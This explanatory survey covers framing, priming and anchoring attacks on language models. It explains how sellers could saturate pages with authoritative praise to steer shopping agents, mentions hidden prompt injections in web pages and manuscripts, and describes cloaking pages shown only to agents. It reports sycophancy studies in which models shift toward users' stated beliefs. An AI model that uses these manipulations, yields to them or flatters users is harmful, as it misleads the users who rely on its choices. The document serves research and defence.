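# Framing and priming attacks on language-model reasoning: how wording, source authority and position shift conclusions

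## What are framing and priming attacks on a language model?

A framing or priming attack leads a language model to a different conclusion by changing how information is presented. The attacker changes the wording, the named source, the text before the question, or the position of the relevant passage, without giving a hidden command or stating a false fact.

Suppose two web pages sell accounting programs with the same price, functions and support hours. The first page only lists these facts. The second also calls its program "the industry-standard solution" and repeats similar phrases in every paragraph. The owner of a small firm asks an agent (a model that takes actions such as searching, choosing or buying for a user) to pick one. If the agent picks the second program 70 times in 100, but favors the first just as strongly when someone moves the praise to that page, then the phrasing made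 the difference, since nothing else changed. Two inputs like these, which differ only in the cue being tested, form a matched pair.

The praise can matter because of how a model produces text. A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From everything in its context window, meaning all the text it can read at once when it produces an answer, it computes a probability for each token that might come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. For a context $c$ and an answer $A$ made of tokens $a_1$ to $a_n$:

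$$p(A \mid c) = p(a_1 \mid c)\; p(a_2 \mid c, a_1) \cdots p(a_n \mid c, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Every factor depends on the whole of $c$, so the price list and the praise around it enter the same calculation as the same kind of input. Training can teach a model to give the praise little weight, but the model has no separate channel that keeps the praise out of the calculation.

In a plain chat, the user writes most of $c$. Retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model answers from documents that a search step has placed in the context window, adds text by other writers. Agents add text by even more writers, because they load web pages, emails and product listings as they work. The user doesn't know most of these writers, and some of them have an interest in what the model concludes.

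### Framing, priming and anchoring in people

The vocabulary comes from psychology. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% took the sure programme. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under the sure programme, while the gamble had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. Only 22% of this group took the sure programme. Saving 200 out of 600 is the same outcome as losing 400, so the wording alone lowered the share who chose the sure programme by 50 percentage points.

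Framing means presenting the same information in different words. Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, in which people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each further life gained or lost counts for a little less than the one before. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) reports that they later estimated an exponent of 0.88 for this curve. Ignoring how people distort probabilities, that makes the gamble worth about 88% of the sure gain when the numbers count lives saved, so people prefer the sure programme. When the numbers count deaths, the gamble feels about 95% as bad as the sure loss, so they prefer the gamble. A language model could show the same pattern without containing any such curve, simply because it learned from text by people who show it.

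The framing effect has replicated well in people. Kühberger estimates it at about 0.60 standard deviations, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries gave nearly the same figure. An older pooled analysis of more than 40 studies found a smaller effect, with 63% choosing the sure option under the gain wording and 41% under the loss wording, less than half the original gap. The effect disappeared when Druckman (2001) stated both outcomes together, that 200 people will be saved and 400 will die.

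Kühberger also distinguishes two kinds of framing. In equivalency framing, the two descriptions are logically the same, as in the disease problem. In emphasis framing, they raise different considerations, as when one speaker presents aid to the poor as a humanitarian act and another presents it as a problem of government spending. The rule that a rational chooser should ignore the description applies only to equivalency framing. In the example of the accounting programs, "industry-standard" adds a vague claim about how many firms use the product, and a careful buyer might give it some weight. Saturation (filling a text with praise or authoritative phrases so that a model's summary or choice leans the same way) is therefore closer to emphasis framing, and an agent that leans a little has not obviously made a mistake. The error is clearest when the cue cannot bear on the answer, as in an arithmetic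 problem.

Priming means shifting the answer to a task by placing irrelevant material before it. In an early experiment described in *Publication bias and low power in field studies on goal priming*, Srull and Wyer had people unscramble sentences about hostile acts and then rate a man named Donald from an ambiguous description. They rated Donald as more hostile than did people who had unscrambled neutral sentences. The evidence for priming in humans is much less consistent than the evidence for framing. People recognise "nurse" faster after reading "doctor", and *Priming of Social Distance?* says that hundreds of laboratories have directly replicated effects of this sort. Researchers have also reported social priming effects, such as thoughts of money making people less helpful and fishy smells making them suspicious, but *Thinking about neither death nor poverty affects delay discounting*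 notes that many such studies are difficult to replicate. The human literature therefore offers little support for a claim that a particular prime works on a model, and the claim needs its own experiment.

Language models show the simplest kind of priming, repetition priming, in which earlier exposure to an item gives it a boost later. *Automatic or Controlled?* (2026) measured this boost in seven base models, which have learned only to continue text, and in eight models trained further to follow instructions. On the paper's scale, the boost ranged from 2.11 to 4.12 in the base models and from 0.61 to 1.85 in the instruction-trained ones, where it also faded as more material came between exposure and test. The public mostly uses instruction-trained models, so results from base models probably overstate the effect of a stray earlier word in everyday use.

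Anchoring is the tendency to make estimates closer to a number seen earlier. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 demonstration, people watched a rigged wheel stop on 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average guess was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

### A push in a chosen direction

Rewording almost any set of questions changes some of a model's answers, but this is of little use to an attacker unless the changes mostly favour one answer. Suppose a rewording changes 10 answers in 100. If five move towards product X and five move away, the seller of X gains nothing. If nine move towards X and one moves away, the seller gains eight percentage points. In the notation above, an attacker who swaps context $c$ for $c'$ needs $p(X \mid c') - p(X \mid c)$ to be positive on average over many questions, and preferably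 over many models. General instability produces large differences with random signs, which tend to cancel out.

*Measuring Pragmatic Influence in Large Language Model Instructions* (2026) makes a similar distinction between prompt sensitivity, which is a model's response to minor variations in input, and "pragmatic framing", which covers emotional language, politeness, claims of authority and storytelling. These framings change how someone makes a request but not what they request. The paper keeps the task fixed and varies only a prefix placed before it, so the same frame can be used with many tasks. This is the right design for testing whether a frame shifts a model's responses in a consistent direction.

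*Emergent Inference-Time Semantic Contamination via In-Context Priming* (2026) gives a small example of a directional effect. It placed numbers in the context before asking models for a list of dinner-party guests. After numbers that extremists use as code, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in a few instances returned lists made up entirely of Nazi leaders. Claude Opus 4.6 drifted towards authoritarian and morally complex figures without going that far. Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three, gave the same mix of guests whatever the numbers were. Where the guest lists shifted, they followed the meaning of the numbers, which separates the effect from noise.

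When a question has a right answer, researchers often report a flip rate, the share of answers that were correct without a cue and become wrong with it. Readers also need to know how many answers flip under a neutral rewording, so they can tell the cue's effect from instability in the model's answers.

### The category in "AI Agent Traps"

The name "framing and priming attack" draws heavily on a taxonomy from Google DeepMind. *AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent trap as content in a web page or other digital resource that is engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent. The paper sorts traps by what they target: perception, reasoning, memory, action, the dynamics among many agents, or the human overseer. The reasoning category includes "biased phrasing, framing and contextual priming", which the paper describes as saturating source text with sentiment-laden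 or authoritative-sounding language, giving "the industry-standard solution" as an example.

Franklin and colleagues propose a statistical mechanism. The added phrases skew the distribution of language in the context window, which makes a model that summarises or combines that text more likely to produce text with the same skew. This fits how models compute probabilities, but the researchers do not measure it, and at least two different processes could produce the skew. The model may simply reuse the words in its context, so that a page full of praise gets a summary full of praise. Or it may treat the praise as evidence, because products called standard in its training text were often the popular ones. Reusing words would affect a summary but might not change a choice between two products, whereas treating praise as evidence would change the choice.

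*AI Agent Traps* contains no experiments of its own. It rests on other people's, and these vary quite different things:

- **Wording.** Sumita and colleagues found framing effects in models that resemble the human ones, and Shafiei and colleagues found that "more" or "less" in a maths question pulls the answer that way.
- **Earlier material.** Lou and Sun studied anchoring. Ben-Zion and colleagues had shopping agents read distressing stories before choosing groceries.
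- **Source.** Germani and Spitale changed only the stated author of a text and saw models' evaluations of it change. Any statement of who made or endorsed a claim is a source cue.
- **Order.** Brucks and Toubia found that the order and labels of the options affect a model's judgments. This is position bias, a change in the answer caused only by the order or place of the information. Liu and colleagues documented the form called "lost in the middle", in which models use the middle of a long input less well than either end.

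Acerbi and Stubbersfield passed stories along chains of model retellings and found that the models were more likely to keep negative, threat-related and stereotype-consistent material than other material. A slant toward such material may therefore survive, or even grow, when one model summarises another's summary.

These studies show that models respond to similar cues, which makes the attack plausible, but none of them measures it by filling a product page with praise and counting what an agent then buys. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"* quotes a post in which Franklin wrote that every type of trap has "documented proof-of-concept attacks". That seems too strong for this category if the proof has to come from the taxonomy's own citations, since most of them are bias experiments, not attacks. The paper is more cautious and says that many of its categories still lack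 standard benchmarks.

### Commands and planted falsehoods

In prompt injection, the better-known attack on agents, someone hides an instruction in a page, perhaps in code that a browser never displays, and the model obeys it as though the user had written it. Verma and Yadav, whom Franklin and colleagues cite, put instructions into the hidden elements of 280 web pages and changed between 15% and 29% of the resulting summaries, depending on the model. A defender can look for an injected command because it is a sentence addressed to the model, but praise contains no such sentence. Franklin and colleagues point out that reasoning traps can get past filters built to catch overt adversarial prompts, and that a subtle trap may look the same as ordinary persuasive writing.

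Academic peer review shows how close an attack can be to ordinary persuasion. Keuper demonstrated that authors can hide instructions in a manuscript in white or tiny type, and that these make a model that helps with the review more likely to recommend acceptance. Hiding such instructions is clearly misconduct, but authors have always been free to describe the same results in warmer words.

The line is harder to draw when the cue comes from the user. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) studies this boundary by comparing explicit instructions to support or challenge a claim with the milder signal of a user who says they "believe" or "think" it, on topics from abortion to physics. A model that argues a side on request is doing its job, because the user's instruction is legitimate, but it is not doing its job if it changes its answer to a physics question because the user "believes" something.

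A planted falsehood differs from both because the attacker inserts an untrue statement. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (2026) includes an example about New Zealand's 2020 abortion law, in which the experimenters supported a false claim with a fabricated search result in the style of a news agency. Across the paper's traces of models meeting planted material, Claude 3.5 tended to detect something odd in the results and rely on its training instead, while GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 treated the fabrications as authoritative. All three are now old models. The New Zealand example combines false content, which a check against the statute would expose, with a news-agency style that would lend the same weight to a true statement. To measure framing alone, an experimenter has to keep the facts true and constant, which many studies of "misleading" text do not do.

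### Who has a motive, and what each can change

Franklin and colleagues name three kinds of attacker: companies that want covert product endorsements, criminals who want private data, and states that want to spread misinformation. Framing works better for companies and states than for criminals. To steal data, an attacker must get the agent to do something its user never asked for, and favorable wording is poorly suited to that. A company selling a product only needs to slightly shift a choice the user already asked the agent to make.

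A seller controls the wording of its own page, the order of the facts on it and the endorsements it mentions, but not the user's question, the rival's page or the operator's standing instructions to the agent. Reviewers and forum posters control only part of someone else's page, but that part may have more influence because it doesn't look like advertising. The search engine or shopping platform decides which documents enter the context window and in what order, so it mostly controls position bias, although sellers already spend money to influence rankings. Users frame their own questions, usually without meaning to.

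Websites may also be able to hide the slant from people. Zychlinski describes servers that recognise a visiting agent from its browser attributes and behaviour and send it a different page from the one people see. Zychlinski was concerned with hidden commands, but the same method would work for praise, and a person who opened the page to check the agent's choice would see only the neutral version.

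## Can the wording of a question change the answer when the facts stay the same?

Arithmetic offers a clean test of how wording affects answers. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) introduces MathComp, a set of 300 pairs of short arithmetic problems in which two people do the same activity and the model has to say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first person's. In one example, both people clean for 8 hours on Monday. Person A cleans half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday, while Person B does the reverse. Both totals are 28 hours, so the answer is "equal".

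### One word in an arithmetic problem

Each problem comes in 14 versions, made from seven wordings that each appear once with the cue at the beginning of the prompt and once with it at the end. One wording is neutral, three ask a direct question containing "more", "less" or "equal" (such as whether Person A spent more), and three give an indirect hint containing one of those words (such as that Person A often spends more). The indirect hint adds a claim about someone's habits, so it is closer to priming than to pure rewording. But the claim has no bearing on the answer, because the problem includes every number the model needs.

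In May 2025, Shafiei and colleagues tested a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Haiku 3.5, and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters. In the main test, the models had to answer with a single word.

Accuracy alone would not show which way a cue pushes, so the paper uses a directional error rate. For an answer $y$, with $\hat{y}_i$ the model's answer to problem $i$ and $y_i$ the correct one:

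$$\mathrm{DirErr}(y) = \frac{|\{i : \hat{y}_i = y \text{ and } y_i \neq y\}|}{|\{i : y_i \neq y\}|}$$

The denominator is the number of problems where $y$ would be wrong, and the numerator is the number of those where the model answered $y$. The correct answer is "equal" in 94 problems, "less" in 119 and "more" in 87, so a model has 94 + 119 = 213 chances to say "more" wrongly. With the neutral wording at the beginning, Sonnet 3.7 did so 56 times, a rate of 56/213, or about 26%.

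That was the lowest figure of the six. Most models leaned towards "more" even without a cue, and the smallest Qwen model wrongly answered "more" 93% of the time. A high rate of wrong "more" answers after a "more" cue therefore means little until one subtracts the neutral rate. The table shows the difference for two models when the indirect hint came at the end of the prompt.

| Model and wording | Wrong "more" | Wrong "less" |
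|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, neutral | 69% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "more" hint | 96% | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, "less" hint | 0.5% | 98% |
| Sonnet 3.7, neutral | 46% | 12% |
| Sonnet 3.7, "more" hint | 25% | 46% |
| Sonnet 3.7, "less" hint | 58% | 20% |

GPT-4o-mini almost always followed the hint. After the "less" hint, it answered "less" to nearly every question. Its accuracy rose from about 34% to 40% because "less" is the most common correct answer, so measuring only accuracy would have made this look like a small improvement.

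These accuracies, calculated from the error counts, show that the models mostly had not solved the problem when they gave their one-word answers. With three possible answers, 34% is about what random guessing would achieve, and Sonnet reached only 37% to 42% under neutral wording. The hint was steering a guess, which is much easier than overturning a finished calculation.

With Sonnet, the effect was reversed. A "more" hint increased its wrong "less" answers, and a "less" hint increased its wrong "more" answers. Shafiei and colleagues suggest that the model's associations with demographic phrases may override the cue, but the reversal also appears in the versions without any such phrase. A simpler explanation may be that, in the paper's examples, the hint is about Person A, while the answer describes Person B relative to Person A. If A often spends more, B presumably spends less, so Sonnet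 may have drawn a reasonable inference from an irrelevant hint. Whatever the cause, the same word pushed two models in opposite directions, so an attacker would have to know which model they were targeting.

The larger models' answers shifted less overall. GPT-4o and Sonnet rarely passed 55% in any direction, while the small models often passed 90% towards the cued word. The main exception was "equal", where an indirect hint at the beginning of the prompt raised Sonnet's wrong "equal" answers from 43% to 95%. The same hint barely affected GPT-4o-mini, which almost never answered "equal" wrongly. The choice of cue word generally mattered more than whether the cue came at the beginning or end of the prompt.

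Shafiei and colleagues also replaced Person A with "a person" and Person B with a phrase such as "a woman" or "an Asian person", and report that identity terms often amplify the drift. With an indirect "less" hint at the beginning, Sonnet's wrong "more" answers rose from 51% to 74–77% for the five racial and ethnic terms, and to about 60% for "a man" and "a woman". This is weaker evidence of social bias than it looks, because the terms for White and Black people had almost the same effect, and all five racial and ethnic terms lowered the error rate under neutral wording. The paper also has no condition that compares "a person" with "another person", so the change of template could account for much of the rise.

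Letting the models reason before answering helped far more than anything else. Asking for the one-word answer in JSON, a machine-readable format, gave about the same results as before, though "equal" biased the answers more strongly. When the models reasoned step by step in ordinary prose, most error rates fell below 30%. When they had to put both reasoning and answer into JSON, "equal" and "less" biased the answers more than they did in prose. Shafiei and colleagues read some of these outputs and found that the arithmetic was often right. If Person B spent more but the prompt stressed "less", a model might write that Person A spends less than Person B, which is true but leads to the wrong label. In the prose condition, the researchers guarded against this mistake by having GPT-4o-mini read each finished explanation and asking it specifically how B's amount compared with A's. Some of the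 advantage of prose may come from this second reading.

No one seems to have published a rerun of MathComp on newer models. The models of 2026 can easily do sums like these when they can write out their work, so the effect has probably shrunk a lot where they do. Any remaining effect would most likely appear in applications that demand an immediate one-word answer.

### Lives saved and lives lost

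Calculation can't settle whether to choose a sure thing or a gamble when both have the same expected outcome. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, gave models four problems modelled on Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem: an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire. The choice has the same structure as in the original, except that in the fund and wildfire problems the gamble's chance of success is between 10% and 50% instead of one in three. Each problem had a gain wording and a loss wording.

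The six models made 11,519 choices in November 2026. All of them answered without reasoning first, and the researchers had to switch off the thinking step only in Gemini 2.5 Flash. For each model, they subtracted the share of safe choices under loss wording from the share under gain wording. For example, GPT-4.1 chose the safe option in every gain-worded run and in 38% of loss-worded runs, a gap of 62 percentage points.

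Most framing tests stop there, but Chandramouli and Gernand also let the models read more before choosing. Seven information cards described the two options' cost, benefits, timing, reliability, worst case, side effects and who would be affected, and a model could open up to two, three or four of them. The gaps, in percentage points, were:

| Model | No cards | Up to 2 | Up to 3 | Up to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
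| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |

Without cards, every model showed the human pattern, and four of the six showed a gap larger than the 50 points in Tversky and Kahneman's original experiment. With cards, the gap was smaller in 17 of 18 cases. Chandramouli and Gernand had decided in advance to treat a gap as negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Only two of the 18 cases met that standard.

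The design doesn't establish that information weakens framing, because the drop between the first two columns mixes the effect of the cards with a change in the prompt's format. Models without cards answered in one turn, while models with cards first requested specific ones and then answered in a second turn. The format stays the same from two cards to four, and there the gap shrank in four models and grew in the other two, by 8 points for Qwen3 and 30 for GPT-4o-mini.

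The cards also favour the safe option. Most of the details they add count against the gamble, such as delays and extra side effects, and only the benefits card gives a reason to take it. With a limit of three or four cards, each model opened the worst-case card in at least 90% of runs. The models already picked the safe option nearly every time under gain wording, so a push towards safety could show up only under loss wording. It would then close the gap between the two wordings even if the models remained just as sensitive to wording. Finally, the benefits card describes what the options save, and the worst-case card describes what they lose. A model that opened both had read both framings, and Druckman's experiment with people suggests that this alone can remove the effect. Only a set of cards balanced between the two options could separate these explanations. None of them explains why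 GPT-4o-mini gambled more often as it read more details that counted against the gamble.

The results also depend heavily on exact wording. With cards available, nearly all of the remaining gap in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from one text, which described an outbreak in which 400 people "will die for certain". On that text, GPT-4.1 took the safe option 73% of the time and GPT-4o 66%, compared with at least 96% in every other problem. The text closely resembles the published disease problem, so the models may have been repeating a pattern from their training data, or the mention of death may have mattered. Without cards, paraphrasing the problems changed the gap by 7 to 50 points, depending on the model.

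*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) found something similar in Jev, a decision model that returns a probability for each option. Loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by 34 points on average in the original scenario, but lowered it by 11 points in an edited version. Jev's choices hardly changed in the original scenario, where it took the sure option in all 500 gain-worded runs and 485 of the 500 loss-worded ones. Recording only the choices would therefore have missed most of the shift. The loss wording would also have been of very little use to an attacker who needed Jev to choose differently.

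So gain-loss framing still affects some models in use in late 2026, but the size and even the direction of the effect can change with the text. Chandramouli and Gernand tested no reasoning models, and they note that Ge and colleagues found such models largely insensitive to the frame. They also cite *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) as evidence that gain and loss wordings can change a model's advice on high-stakes questions.

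### Statements, questions and "right?"

Users can frame a request by stating a claim instead of asking about it. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied this using 40 debatable yes-or-no questions, such as whether al dente pasta is preferable to soft pasta. They turned each question into ten statements, half affirming the claim and half denying it. Some were plain claims, some began with "I believe" or "I am convinced", and some attributed the view to "the user". GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered every version ten times.

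Two models then graded the replies from 0 to 15 for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. Replies to questions scored close to zero, and Dubois and colleagues report that replies to statements scored 24 percentage points higher. Among the statements, plain claims drew the least sycophancy, beliefs drew more, and convictions drew the most. "I believe" also drew more sycophancy than "the user believes".

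The scale itself probably accounts for part of the gap between questions and statements. Graders looked for things like excessive agreement with the user, which is hardly possible when the user has expressed no view. The rise from plain claims to convictions is better evidence, because all of those prompts express a view.

Bhalla and Gligorić (2026), in *SWAY*, avoid graders altogether. They add a nudge for or against an answer to the end of a prompt, force the model to reply with a single token, and compare how often it gives the answer after each nudge:

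$$S = \log_{10} \frac{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge for}) + \tau}{P(\text{answer} \mid \text{nudge against}) + \tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ is one millionth and prevents division by zero. A score of 0 means the nudge made no difference, and a score of 1 means the model gave the answer ten times as often when nudged towards it. On a task where models had to pick the better of two responses, Llama 4 Scout scored 1.83 when the nudge was a confident imperative, a ratio of about 68 to 1. It never scored above 0.06, or about 1.1 to 1, when the nudge was a question. Plain statements also had strong effects. On moral disputes from Reddit, Mistral Large 3 scored 0.70 after confident statements, a ratio of 5 to 1.

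The largest scores are hard to interpret. Mistral's score of 5.97 in one condition looks like a ratio of almost a million to one. With 500 prompts per dataset, a score that high is possible only if Mistral never chose the answer when nudged away from it, leaving only $\tau$ in the denominator. Results for imperatives are also hard to interpret, since a model that goes along with one may simply be following an instruction.

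Claude models moved less. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.13 on the moral disputes, or about 1.3 to 1. Haiku 4.5 moved against the nudge on debate questions. After the most confident nudges in question form, it said "yes" about nine times as often when the nudge pointed to "no" as when it pointed to "yes".

That reversal is common in newer models, at least for one kind of sentence. Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, tested 106 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 20 everyday decisions such as what to name a cat or which job offer to take. In the neutral version, the user asks whether Luna is the better name. In a second version, the user asserts that it is and adds "right?", and in a third, the user adds "maybe?". Parikh ran every test for both options so that a model's existing preference for one of them would cancel out.

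Adding "right?" lowered the share of yes answers from 48% to 41% on average, so assertions don't always draw more agreement than questions. The direction depends on the age of the model. The effect went from +4 points in GPT-3.5 Turbo to −28 in GPT-6.1 Sol, and from +7 in Claude 3 Haiku to −39 in Claude Sonnet 5.5. The progression isn't smooth, and the effect never turned negative in DeepSeek's models.

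Parikh's other results are evidence against explaining this as a healthy suspicion of leading questions. When the user said "I've settled on Luna" and then asked whether it was the better choice, agreement rose by 24 points on average, and it rose in 105 of the 106 models. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed 28 points less often after "right?" but 48 points more often after the user had announced a decision, even though both wordings reveal the same preference. Models also supported a hesitant user more than a confident one, agreeing more with "maybe?" than with "right?" in 103 of 106 cases, by 27 points on average.

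The measured effect of "right?" also depends on the neutral question used for comparison. When Parikh named both options in the prompt, the average effect was only −1.4 points. When the neutral question was "Should I go with Luna?", it was −17 points. Most of this difference comes from the neutral question, to which models said yes 31% of the time in the first case and 71% in the second. A study that uses only one neutral wording can therefore make the same models look either balanced or contrarian.

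The three studies measure slightly different things. Dubois and colleagues graded replies of 150 to 200 words, while Parikh allowed only "yes" or "no", and a "no" could also be a refusal to judge. In all three, a plainly stated commitment moves most models towards the user's view, including models released in 2026. The resistance to "right?" seems specific to that wording. Developers may have trained it in, since Parikh found no trace of it at any training stage of four open models, but the study cannot show what that training was.

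### Do the two wordings really say the same thing?

McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2025) argue in *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* that logically equivalent wordings often give the reader different information, so a framing effect is not necessarily an error. An 85% survival rate is logically equivalent to a 15% mortality rate, but speakers do not choose between the two at random. People are more likely to call a cup "half empty" if it used to be full, and more likely to describe a research team by its successes if they think the team is good. A doctor who mentions survival is therefore hinting that the treatment compares well with the alternatives, and a patient who takes the hint is reasoning correctly.

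Sher and McKenzie (2006) made this into a stricter test in *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*. Under it, two descriptions count as equivalent only if a listener can infer nothing useful from the speaker's choice between them. A language model has learned from text by people whose choice of words carries such information, so it could have learned to draw the same inferences, and it would be right to do so when reading an honest doctor's letter.

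The argument is weaker for the disease problem, where both options come in the same frame. One would have to explain why a speaker who describes both options in terms of lives saved is hinting that the sure one is better, and McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has established this. The argument is weaker still for the models in Chandramouli and Gernand's experiment, because the prompts include no speaker whose attitude a model could infer.

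Another objection, from David Mandel, is that people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200" and "400 people will die" as "at least 400". On that reading, the sure option is better in the first version than in the second, so it makes sense to prefer it only in the first. In his experiment, 58% chose the sure option under the gain wording and 26% under the loss wording. With the word "exactly" added, the figures were 59% and 43%. The gap halved, but with about 38 people in each group, the reduction was not statistically significant. In *Exactly*, Joe Simmons and Leif Nelson (2013) repeated the test with about 98 people per group and still found a strong framing effect. A colleague of theirs who always uses "exactly" in class had seen figures of 63% and 25% over two years.

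The question is still open for language models. Two of Chandramouli and Gernand's paraphrases contain "exactly", but one adds it only to a gain-worded problem and the other only to a loss-worded one, so they can't isolate its effect. The researchers also note that their outbreak texts may not be exact complements, because one gives only the number of people saved and the other explicitly gives the number who will die, 400.

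McKenzie and colleagues also argue, without relying on hints, that someone may have no settled preference between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving 600. If neither option is better by that person's own values, choosing the first under one wording and the second under the other is inconsistent, but neither choice is a mistake. In one of their experiments, people whose choice had changed with the wording tended to say afterwards that this was reasonable, and arguments for and against consistency barely changed their minds.

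This doesn't excuse the MathComp errors, because the totals are the same however the question is worded. But it does mean that not all of the 60-point gap in the disease problem is error, and that we should expect a good reader to be somewhat sensitive to "85% survive."

Wording is a less reliable hint when the writer has an interest in the outcome. A doctor's wording is useful because a doctor with a worse treatment might have described it differently. A seller will choose the flattering description whether the product is good or bad, so the choice carries no information and a careful reader should ignore it. If a user has no settled preference between two products, either purchase is acceptable, but an agent that follows the wording for thousands of such users lets the seller decide which product they buy.

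## Do irrelevant numbers or emotional text read beforehand shift later judgments?

Researchers mostly test anchoring in language models in two ways. In the two-step test, they ask whether a quantity is higher or lower than some number, then ask for an estimate. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, asked models whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, or used a low number in other runs, before asking how many it has. In the irrelevant-number test, the prompt opens with a number unrelated to the question, such as a slot machine result of 114.

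### Measuring the pull of a number

The usual measure for the two-step test is an anchoring index, which divides the change in the median estimate by the change in the anchor:

$$I = \frac{M_{\text{high}} - M_{\text{low}}}{A_{\text{high}} - A_{\text{low}}}$$

In an invented example using the fjord question, the median estimate is 1,000 after a low anchor of 500 and 1,900 after a high anchor of 2,500, so the index is 900/2,000, or 0.45. The index is 0 if the anchor made no difference and 1 if the estimates moved as far as the anchor did. Tversky and Kahneman's rigged wheel gives 20/55, or 0.36, and Huang and colleagues put the usual range for people at 0.4 to 0.6.

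Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave 62 questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, with 30 runs of each. GPT-4 had an anchoring index of about 0.45, compared with 0.61 in people. But most of the anchors were relevant hints, such as facts or expert opinions, and expert opinions shifted answers the most. Someone who doesn't know the answer should move towards an expert's estimate, so GPT-4's index reflects both bias and reasonable use of evidence.

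Huang and colleagues ran both tests on 11 models, with 60 questions for the two-step test and 40 for the irrelevant-number test, and asked each question about 100 times per condition. They counted a question as anchored in the two-step test if the difference was statistically significant and the index exceeded 0.4. In the irrelevant-number test, the change in the answer had to be statistically significant and average more than 20%. The table shows the share of anchored questions for six of the models.

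| Model | Two-step test | Irrelevant number |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 48% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | 20% |
| GPT-4o | 37% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B (thinking) | 33% | 5% |

Most of the effect of the irrelevant number disappears in the stronger models. For Qwen3, 5% is two questions out of 40. The two-step effect declines much less, and I think the most likely reason is that the anchor in that test isn't really irrelevant.

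Someone who asks whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords seems to think 2,500 is plausible. Similarly, a doctor who describes a treatment by its survival rate seems to think the treatment is good.

Neither measure records the direction of a shift, so a model that moved away from the anchors would also count as anchored. The irrelevant-number test also compares a prompt that has the slot-machine sentence with one that has no extra sentence, so some of the change may come from adding a sentence, whatever it says. Huang and colleagues chose questions whose answers the models didn't know, so these rates probably overstate the effect on familiar facts.

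### Shifts that a single answer can hide

A model can answer "30%" after both a low and a high anchor even though the high anchor made "40%" much more likely. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, looked for such shifts by calculating the probability of every answer from "0%" to "100%". After rescaling these 101 probabilities to add up to 1, the average answer is:

$$E = \sum_{i=0}^{100} i\,p_i$$

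The prompts followed the wheel experiment. A spinner or game produced 10 or 65. The model then had to say whether a percentage, such as the share of United Nations members that are Asian countries, was higher or lower than that number, and estimate the actual percentage. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of the main analysis because models may have seen the published experiment in training.

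Changing the anchor from 10 to 65 raised the average answer by a median of 7.17 percentage points across six models. That is about 0.13 of the 55-point gap between the anchors, roughly a third of the figure for Tversky and Kahneman's participants. Most shifts were towards the anchor, and this held for other pairs 55 points apart, from 15 and 70 up to 35 and 90. Llama 2 7B showed some large shifts but also some reversals. All six models are small and old, the earliest being GPT-2, and each was tested on only five questions per set of anchors.

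Valencia-Clavijo also removed parts of the prompt in every possible combination to measure the anchor's contribution to the probabilities. In GPT-Neo, this contribution was often smaller for the high anchor even though the estimate rose. This can happen because the measure averages over all 101 answers, so it shows whether the anchor makes percentages in general more likely but can miss a shift from low percentages to high ones.

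### Confidence and resistance

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman, 2026) describes an earlier experiment by Owusu and Feldman that compared anchoring with models' confidence. Models could resist an anchor when they were confidently wrong, but models with low confidence remained susceptible even when they were accurate.

An irrelevant number, or anchor, should affect a model's answer more when the model is uncertain, because of how models turn scores into probabilities. In an invented example with two possible answers, a lead of 3 points in the model's internal score gives the leading answer a probability of 95%. An anchor that reduces the lead by 1 point lowers the probability only to 88%. If the lead is 0.2 points, the same reduction lowers the probability from 55% to 31%, and the model changes its answer. An attacker would therefore do better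 to place a number next to an uncertain estimate, such as the value of a used car, than next to a well-known fact.

### Tracing the anchor through the model

To study how an anchor number influences the answer, Owusu and colleagues turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine options, including the correct answer and both anchors. One question had a correct answer of 27 days and anchors of 15 and 49. Each prompt began with a slot-machine sentence containing one of the anchors. The control version replaced the anchor with a string of X's of the same token length, so it matched the anchored prompt much more closely than a prompt without the sentence would.

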